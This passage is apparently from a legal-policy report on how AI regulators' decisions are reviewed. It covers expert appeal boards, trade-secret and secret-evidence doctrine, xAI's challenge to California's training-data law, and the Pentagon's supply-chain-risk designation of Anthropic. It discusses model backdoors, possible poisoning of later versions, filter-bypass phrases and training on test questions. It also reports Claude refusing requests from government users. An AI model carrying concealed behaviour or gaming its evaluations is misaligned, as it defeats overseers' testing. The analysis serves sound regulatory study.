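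An expert board could find mistakes that judges might leave alone. Suppose the Commission ordered a developer to send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and show from the results that the model gives harmful help less than once in 10,000. Even if the model refused all 1,000, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The developer would need about 30,000 refusals in a row. As with benpat, the order would require a result that the test could not produce, and the board could cancel that requirement but keep the test.

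Judges could follow this example if the developer explained it, but they would struggle more with a dispute about whether the testers had tried hard enough to get round the model's safeguards. To decide that, a board would need one member who had designed and run such tests and another who knew the relevant danger, such as a biologist or a security specialist. A pool of part-time members would make it easier to match experts to cases. Many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer or for an evaluator that the AI Office hires, so the board would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

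The AI Office's scientific panel could not also serve as the board, because it would be reviewing decisions based on its own warnings. The board could not sit inside the AI Office either, because the Office is part of the Commission. Führ and colleagues think it makes sense that a body within an agency cannot overrule the Commission, so the EU would probably have to create a separate agency or pass a law allowing an outside board to overrule the Commission.

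The board would also need access to the exact version of the model, the AI Office's test code and the full logs, along with enough computing power to repeat some tests. ECHA's board relies mostly on what the two sides submit, which would be risky here because a small change in how testers prompt a model can change the result.

If each case took 15 months, a developer might have replaced the model before the board ruled. The joint board for the EU's financial supervisors has two months to decide, which would be a better target. Automatically suspending contested decisions during an appeal would be dangerous. It spares chemical companies the cost of tests that ECHA had no right to order, but if the Commission had restricted a model because it helped people make weapons, suspension would put the model back in use during the appeal. The board should have to decide on suspension case by case,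 within days.

The board should hear from others besides developers, to avoid the one-sided evidence that Krajewski sees in the EU courts. REACH lets the country that evaluated a substance intervene in an appeal without proving an interest, and an AI law could give the scientific panel the same right. It could also let the panel appeal when the Commission does not act on one of the panel's warnings. ECHA's rules do not let anyone appeal against inaction.

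## Trade secrets and secret evidence in reviewed decisions

A board reviewing an AI regulator's tests would need the full logs, but the developer will want to keep them from competitors, and some of the logs might help a terrorist. Anyone who objects to the decision may then have to argue against evidence they have never seen. Commercial secrecy normally keeps evidence from the public and competitors but not from the company, which knows its own secrets, while security secrecy often keeps it from the person the decision harms.

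### Pesticide data as property

American companies must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and support the application with safety studies. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies. In 1978 Congress let the EPA disclose health and safety data even if this revealed trade secrets, and use one company's data to judge a competitor's application. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying for it.

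In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government had taken it depended on what the law promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Does disclosure take property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific to pesticide data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets and the EPA accepted as such | Yes, unless the company gets adequate compensation |
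| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with health and safety data open to disclosure | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted data anyway because it wanted to sell pesticides. Even for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, it could claim money but could not stop the disclosure. Sandra Day O'Connor, the only US Supreme Court justice to dissent, thought the company could also have expected secrecy before 1972.

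The 1978 law treated evidence of safety differently from manufacturing know-how. The EPA could reveal a manufacturing process only if necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It also needed the company's consent before giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide makers. The trial judge had thought the EPA's decision to register a product gave the public all the assurance it needed, but the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much disclosure was enough.

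A similar division would suit AI. The results of a test for dangerous knowledge resemble health data, and the recipe for training the model resembles a manufacturing process. But *Monsanto* relied on an exchange of data for permission to sell. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government tried to extend that reasoning to raisin growers, and Chief Justice Roberts replied that raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide. A law that licensed AI models would fit *Monsanto* well. SB 53 does not license models, so a developer could argue that it gets nothing in return for disclosing information, although a model that can help make weapons is dangerous, as pesticides are.

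### Who has to show harm

The US Freedom of Information Act lets outsiders request documents the government holds, but it exempts confidential commercial information. For decades, courts generally decided what was confidential by asking whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, after the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The US Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises the new rule, under which information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is essential.

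Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He wrote that a tool for examining how officials deal with companies "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so".

European law requires more of the company. Another drug company asked the European Medicines Agency for the clinical study report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The agency decided to release the report with some passages removed. PTC argued that the agency should have presumed the whole report confidential.

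PTC lost its attempt to keep documents confidential, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains. An agency may apply a general presumption of confidentiality or review a document passage by passage. Before the agency decides, a company that wants a passage withheld must say what the data are and how their release would harm it. PTC had not done this, and the judges would not consider witness statements that arrived after the decision. This is similar to the Chenery rule, which stops American agencies from adding reasons late, but here it applied to a company's reasons for secrecy.

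A judge blocked the report's release in July 2016 while the case was pending (Brick Court Chambers, *European Medicines Agency ordered not to disclose clinical study report*, 2016), and the agency's appeal against that order failed in 2017 (Brennan, *EU Court of Justice Denies EMA Appeal to Release Documents*, 2017). This caution is reasonable because no court can make a published secret private again. But the final ruling came four years after the agency's decision, which is longer than most AI models stay in use.

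Under *Argus Leader*, a developer that gave an American agency a test report under a promise of secrecy could probably keep all of it from the public, even if disclosure would only embarrass the company. The *PTC* approach is better for safety evidence because the company must identify the sentences whose disclosure would hurt it. SB 53 similarly requires developers to justify their redactions, but outsiders have no procedure for contesting them.

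### Results without methods

Glyphosate is one of the most widely used weedkillers in the EU. In 2015 a World Health Organization (WHO) agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. They disagreed partly because EFSA had relied on unpublished company studies that the WHO agency had not assessed.

Four members of the European Parliament asked for the studies. EFSA released the raw data and tables of findings from 75 of them but withheld the methods sections and the discussion of results, saying that scientists could check its work without those sections. The members sued over the 12 studies they considered most important, all on rats and mice.

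In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), the EU General Court annulled the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to disclose information about glyphosate. EFSA could not rely on the companies' commercial interests, because EU law gives those interests no weight against disclosure of information that "relates to emissions into the environment". Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so it is actually released into the environment, and the public must be able to check whether the regulator assessed those emissions correctly. The court interpreted the rule to cover the effects of emissions as well as the amounts released, according to the European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court in Cases T-716/14, T-329/17* (2019).

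EFSA's argument was weak on the science too. A table of tumours is hard to interpret without knowing how the laboratory kept, dosed and examined the animals. A score on an AI test is also hard to interpret if the developer doesn't say how many attempts the model had, or whether its safeguards were on. But the ruling depended on an environmental statute's rule about emissions, which doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. A legislature would have to establish that commercial interests cannot justify withholding evidence of danger to the public to get the same result for AI.

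### How courts handle secret material

Courts have several ways to use evidence without publishing it. They run roughly from the least secretive to the most:

1. **Two versions.** A party files the complete document under seal and a public copy with the secret parts removed. The members of parliament in *Hautala* did this themselves. They asked the court to treat parts of their own application as confidential, and Monsanto, which had joined the case on EFSA's side, received a non-confidential version.
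2. **A test of the claim.** The party that wants secrecy must justify it. In American disputes over access to documents, the agency usually has to list what it has withheld and give a reason for each item.
3. **A protective order.** The judge lets the other side's outside lawyers and experts read the material if they promise to use it only in the case. The order often excludes company lawyers who advise on prices or products, because they could not forget what they had read. A judge can punish anyone who breaks it.
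4. **A non-confidential summary.** Lawyers bound by a protective order can't tell their client what they saw, so the client needs a summary. In cases about unfairly cheap imports, American and EU authorities require companies to summarise their secret data in enough detail for others to understand the substance. If a company refuses without good reason, the authority can disregard the data.
5. **Inspection by the judge alone.** The judge reads the material in private, and the other side sees none of it.

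Private inspection works best for simple questions, such as whether a document contains a chemical formula. It works badly for technical evidence, because nobody present has a reason to look for mistakes. In the smoked fish case, the fish company noticed that researchers had injected the fish with far more spores than occur in nature. A judge reading the study alone would probably have missed this.

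Britain has a partial remedy in some national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person, but normally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing the evidence. For AI tests, the advocate would need a technical expert with the same clearance.

### A wind farm near a Navy range

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in or near Oregon airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that screens foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had presented its arguments to the committee, but nobody had told it what evidence it needed to rebut.

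In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that although the law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, they could still review whether the government had followed a fair procedure before taking away Ralls's property. The Constitution entitled the company to at least notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government did not have to show Ralls anything classified.

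This protects a company well if the important evidence is unclassified. If all of it is classified, the company may learn very little, and *Ralls* did not require a summary of classified evidence. The court also did not consider whether the evidence was strong enough to justify the sale. The two sides settled in 2015.

### A frozen fortune

EU judges went further in a case about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council had listed in 2001 as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, but the Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008, partly because nobody had told him why he was listed. The Commission then sent him a short UN summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen.

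In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice held that an authority must disclose the evidence it relies on against a person, at least in summary, and answer that person's comments. If the person contests the reasons, the authority bears the burden of proving them.

For security reasons, the authority may withhold evidence from the person affected by its decision, but not from the judges. The judges first check whether the secrecy is justified. If it is not, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence to the person, they decide the case without it. If the secrecy is justified, they look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary, and consider how far they can trust evidence that the person had no chance to answer.

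One proven reason is enough to uphold a decision if it could support the decision by itself. The judges found that most of the reasons in the summary given to Kadi were detailed enough for him to answer, and that one was too vague. But the EU institutions had produced no evidence for any of them, so freezing his assets was unlawful. The UN had already taken him off its sanctions list the year before the ruling.

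*Kadi II* gives better protection than *Ralls* because a judge checks the facts. But when a government relies on information from an ally that refuses to share the source, as the EU did here, it must drop a measure that may have been justified. That drawback seems acceptable when the alternative is to freeze someone's money for more than a decade on an allegation that no court has tested.

### xAI and the training-data law

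Companies can also challenge a disclosure law before they have disclosed much. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether any of it is personal.

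xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it published a brief summary that, by its own account, revealed no secrets.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not said what was distinctive about its own. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). PTC had lost for much the same reason. A company can be specific without giving up the secret by describing it to the judge under seal.

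The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a law that forces a company to address the public often faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal applied a more lenient intermediate test because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which helps customers choose between products. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

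xAI appealed, arguing that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). It also says that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual and help people compare products. According to Popular AI, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the lawsuit, and the law remains in force.

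A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Transformer adds that even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing, though a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI expects the courts to side with California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

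Preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than satisfying curiosity, which should help SB 53. But its reports are meant to protect everyone, not just customers, so they are harder to describe as commercial speech. A duty to justify a release could be even more vulnerable. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer that reports that its model answered 12 of 100 questions is stating a fact, but one that calls the remaining risk acceptable is doing something closer to giving an opinion. A legislature could reduce this legal risk by having developers send the full justification to a regulator and publish only the facts. The public would then see less of the reasoning, so it would matter more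 who could inspect it.

### Which parts of a deployment justification to keep secret

A developer's written case for releasing a model could be divided like this:

| | Publish | Show outside experts under a protective order | Show only security-cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Methods, scores, number of attempts, failed runs | Full logs and unpublished test questions | The model's detailed answers about weapons |
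| Safeguards | What each one should prevent and how often it failed | Code and training methods | Detection rules that attackers could evade |
| Weaknesses | How serious each one is and whether the developer has fixed it | The cause, once there is a fix | Working instructions for exploiting it |

Even harmless test questions need some protection, because developers could train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it safer. The methods should be public for the reason *Hautala* illustrates. A commercial secret belongs in the middle column, where an independent expert can read it but a competitor's employees can't. The protective order would have to temporarily bar that expert from related work for a rival developer.

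Weaknesses are the hardest part to handle. If a particular phrase lets users get past a filter, publishing it would help attackers, but hiding the problem entirely would mislead everyone else. The developer could publish a summary saying that testers got past the filter in, for example, 3 of 50 attempts, and give the phrase only to cleared reviewers. The secrecy should end once the developer has fixed the problem in every version still in use. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't fix those copies, so the phrase may have to stay secret for much longer.

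If the case for release depends on a secret safeguard, a reviewer could borrow the rule from *Kadi II* and give the safeguard no weight until someone independent has examined it. The same rule should apply to a regulator that restricts a model because of secret intelligence. The regulator could tell the developer that it had evidence of a foreign group using the model to plan cyberattacks, without revealing how it knew. The developer could then check its own records for such use, and a judge could see the intelligence itself.

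## The Pentagon's risk finding against Anthropic: two courts, opposite results

In 2026 the US government declared Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, a risk to national security. Unlike Ralls and Kadi, Anthropic could eventually read the case against it, because the government filed its entire record on a California court's public docket. Two federal courts reviewed closely related decisions and reached opposite results within a month.

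### The dispute over two contract terms

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Most of the history is undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with special models, called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers got. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick a target and fire without a human decision. While those terms applied, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance.

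In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract must let the Pentagon use the product for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data. On 24 February Hegseth gave him three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

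In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

The written justification came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memorandum. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday.

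He used two statutes, and Congress had assigned them to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| By doing what? | Sabotaging, maliciously adding an unwanted function to, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding an unwanted function to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating a product |
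| Must the agency warn the company first? | The statute does not require it | Yes, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| What must the agency find? | That exclusion is necessary and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Which court reviews? | A federal district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on 27 August | The Pentagon, on 25 September |

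### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all the measures in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She called the government's record "slim". Almost everything in it that supported the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or came from the lawsuit. The exception was a contractor's background report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

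In his memorandum, Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" but did not explain how they would work. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

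Lin held that this kind of distrust did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as covering hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract.

Hegseth had also stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record discussed any. The law required him to explain this point to Congress, and he did not do so in his six identical letters to congressional committees. An obvious alternative was to use the ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government argued in court that those rules would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum. The Pentagon's regulations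 also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael held a different post and was negotiating the contract whose failure had led to the designation.

Lin then applied the *State Farm* test. She found the Pentagon's reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence, and its failure to discuss milder measures suggested that it had overlooked an important aspect of the problem. She also found signs of pretext, relying on the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*. The government argued that officials may favour an outcome before they study it, and cited a case where the Supreme Court had accepted this. But the agency in that case took six weeks to reach its new decision, while the Pentagon took two working days.

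The Pentagon's explanation changed as well. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of future updates. By the summer the government was saying that Anthropic might "poison" a new version, and that real-time access was not the government's true concern.

Lin admitted one document from outside the record, an email from Michael to Amodei, because she had already found evidence of bad faith. Michael sent it on 4 March, the day after the designation, and wrote about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

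The speed of the designation is stronger evidence about the Pentagon's procedure than about its motive. The two sides had been negotiating for months, so officials already had some information to work from on 2 March. The email can also support either side, since a customer that objected only to a contract term would be glad to settle it. But the government weakened that explanation by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, a signed contract would not have removed the risk.

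She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair hearing before acting. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties with the company. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. The government asked Lin to send the designation back without cancelling it, but she refused because the defects were serious and no evidence of harm had emerged during five months under her earlier injunction. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

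### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April the three-judge D.C. Circuit panel had refused to suspend the section 4713 decision while reviewing it. The panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, MeriTalk reports.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the statute. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation also left the Pentagon unsure that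 Claude would perform as needed.

As Katsas described those restrictions, Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and it trains the model to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. According to Amodei, this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Unlike a contract, which restricts only the customer, training affects what the model will do whatever the contract allows.

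The majority held that the Pentagon's notice to Anthropic was fair because the department promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company contest them. The Pentagon issued its decision on reconsideration by early June, and the court later combined Anthropic's second petition with its first, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

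The majority agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy of AI safety is protected speech and that the exclusion harmed it, but found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces their argument from the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only when Anthropic rejected its terms. Katsas dismissed the insults in Hegseth's post as a poor guide to whether the decision was lawful, and noted that even the post was mainly about the contract.

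Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the speech claim. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

### Statutes, records and deference

The split is due in good part to the statutes' wording. Under section 4713 the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary, and "manipulate" is arguably broader than "subvert". Still, both definitions begin with sabotage and malicious functions, so a court could have read "any person" as covering only people who do something similar. The refusals are good evidence that Claude might not do everything the Pentagon wanted, but they don't settle the legal question of whether a supplier that announces its restrictions in advance is "manipulating" its product.

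The statutes' different definitions explain only part of the difference between the two rulings. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no reasoning behind that finding, while the D.C. Circuit let the exclusion stand. The constitutional claims also do not depend on the definitions.

On the speech claim, the two courts reviewed different measures and assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which are harder to explain as a contract dispute. Under her circuit's precedents, once Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

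On the question of notice, Lin relied largely on the D.C. Circuit's own earlier cases. They require much the same steps as *Ralls* before the government labels an organisation a security risk, unless the government can show a particular need for urgency. She found no urgency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. Section 4713 expressly allows the government to delay notice in urgent cases, which gave it a firmer basis for acting before notifying Anthropic.

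The two courts also focused on different facts about Claude. Lin examined whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it, while Katsas looked at what Anthropic had already trained into it. Both accounts can be right, since a model that nobody outside the Pentagon can interfere with may still refuse an order.

The judges drew different conclusions from some of the same evidence. The California record included refusals by Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude but did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that the company had no objection. This appears to be the overseas incident that Katsas mentioned. Lin saw nothing in this evidence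 to suggest sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw reason to doubt that Claude would work when the military needed it.

Much of the remaining difference was in how far the judges deferred to the government. Katsas and Rao treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but wrote that even "maximum deference" could not make up for the lack of any concrete reason to expect sabotage.

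### Supporters and critics

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But AFPI quotes him as saying that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, Eastman (2026) likewise presents the ruling as confirming that the Pentagon does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could disrupt essential operations.

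The fear of a veto had some basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. That is a good reason for a military customer to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason for it to tell its contractors to do the same.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaving contractors less certain of their legal position. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, although the statute's legislative history suggests that Congress had other threats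 in mind. Judges disagree about how much weight such history deserves, and Frazier accepts that it does not settle the question.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

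Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch, and expects it to rehear Anthropic's case. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent makes the prediction more plausible. The case was still open in November.

In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic have failed in court.

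### Judging claims about a model's behaviour

Whether Anthropic could shut Claude off in the middle of an operation depended on who had access to the model, so Lin could check this without knowing how Claude produces its answers. One Anthropic executive described the access arrangements, and the government offered nothing to contradict him and then dropped the claim.

It is much harder to judge whether a future version might contain a hidden flaw. Lin observed that the Pentagon tests every version, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such a flaw. The Pentagon had to supply that explanation, so she was entitled to rule against it. But her ruling does not establish that the tests would find deliberately concealed behaviour.

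At the D.C. Circuit hearing, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks apply to every large language model. If they alone could justify a risk finding, the Pentagon could exclude any AI developer. But a court that insisted on knowing exactly how a model might fail could be asking for evidence that nobody can yet produce.

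The Pentagon could have given Claude Gov and two rival models the same 1,000 lawful military tasks and counted the refusals. If Claude had refused 40 and the others 2 or 3, the court would have had direct evidence for its main concern. Similar refusal counts for all three would have suggested that the problem was not specific to Anthropic.

Katsas based his description of Claude's restrictions on Anthropic's statements. The company had presented Claude's training as a safety measure, but the court used it as evidence of a risk to the customer. A developer that hopes to sell to the military may therefore describe its safeguards less frankly, which would make its deployment justification less useful to everyone else.

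Both cases are about procurement, and neither court decided whether Anthropic could release Claude. A government can decline to buy a model it finds inconvenient, but a regulator needs a legal ground to keep one from the public. The statutes also concern sabotage of government systems, not harm to ordinary people. The Pentagon complained that Claude might refuse too many requests, while a regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know whether Claude refused enough of the dangerous ones.

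## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

The Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic failed in one court and survived in another, although much of the evidence was the same. In the older disputes too, the result depended on the statute, the record and the reviewer as well as the quality of the reasons.

### The cases by the five questions

| Case | Who gave reasons? | On what record? | Answering which objection? | Before which reviewer? | With what consequence? |
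|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | NHTSA | Its rulemaking file, including surveys of drivers | Why not require airbags? | US Supreme Court | Remand; a new rule followed |
| Smoked fish | FDA | Files it assembled for the lawsuit | Would the heat ruin whitefish? | Federal appeals court | Rule invalid for most whitefish |
| Census question | Commerce Secretary | Over 12,000 pages of internal papers | Was the stated reason the real one? | US Supreme Court | Remand; question dropped |
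| Benzene | OSHA | Studies mostly of high exposure | Is the existing risk significant? | US Supreme Court | Limit struck down; readopted in 1987 |
| Nuclear waste | NRC | Staff studies that admitted doubts | Might stored waste leak? | US Supreme Court | Upheld |
| Asbestos | EPA | 45,000 pages, with late exposure estimates | Would a milder measure be enough? | Fifth Circuit | Remand; ban never reissued |
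| Greenhouse gases | EPA | A petition and 50,000 comments | Do the gases endanger people? | US Supreme Court | Remand; danger finding in 2009, withdrawn in 2026 |
| Ski resort | Forest Service | An environmental impact statement | Is there a full plan to protect the deer? | US Supreme Court | Approval stood |
| Antibiotic in feed | EU Council | Experts' opinion and Danish data | Why depart from the experts? | EU Court of First Instance | Ban upheld |
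| White pigment | European Commission | Chiefly one rat study | Did the dust clump together? | EU courts | Annulment |
| Benpat | ECHA | A test guideline and expert comments | Can the tests work? | Board of appeal, then General Court | Order partly cancelled |
| Kadi's assets | EU institutions | A summary with no evidence behind it | Are the allegations true? | EU Court of Justice | Freeze unlawful |
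| Anthropic | Pentagon | Mostly papers from two working days (California case) | Why not simply stop buying? | Two federal courts | One exclusion cancelled, one upheld |

Reviewers caught a bad reason most easily when they could compare it with something definite. NHTSA's own rule already allowed airbags, so even people who knew nothing about car safety could see that the agency had not discussed them. Benpat does not dissolve at the concentration the test needed. The Commerce Department's own papers showed an official still looking for a rationale. In each case the challenger had the document that exposed the problem, but the fish smokers saw the FDA's studies six years too late to comment on them.

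Courts were most likely to accept weak reasons where the law required little. The Forest Service, for example, had to describe the danger to the deer but could then accept it. Courts also tended to uphold predictions, because nobody could show, for instance, that the NRC was wrong about waste that would stay buried for thousands of years. Judges rarely decided how much data was enough. The Environmental Law Institute's *EPA On Appeal* summarises a study of more than 300 appeals from the 1990s, in which courts declined to second-guess the EPA on the adequacy of its data.

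Agencies in these cases lost more often for ignoring a question than for answering it badly. A judge can notice a missing answer without technical training. An agency can therefore protect a poor decision by mentioning every issue, and a long explanation may be no better reasoned than a short one.

### What agencies do after losing

In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) tested most administrative lawyers' assumption that a court's ruling changes what an agency does next. As part of a study of federal appeals between 1965 and 1985, they followed up cases that courts had sent back to agencies. About 40 per cent of these cases ended in a major change in the challenger's favour.

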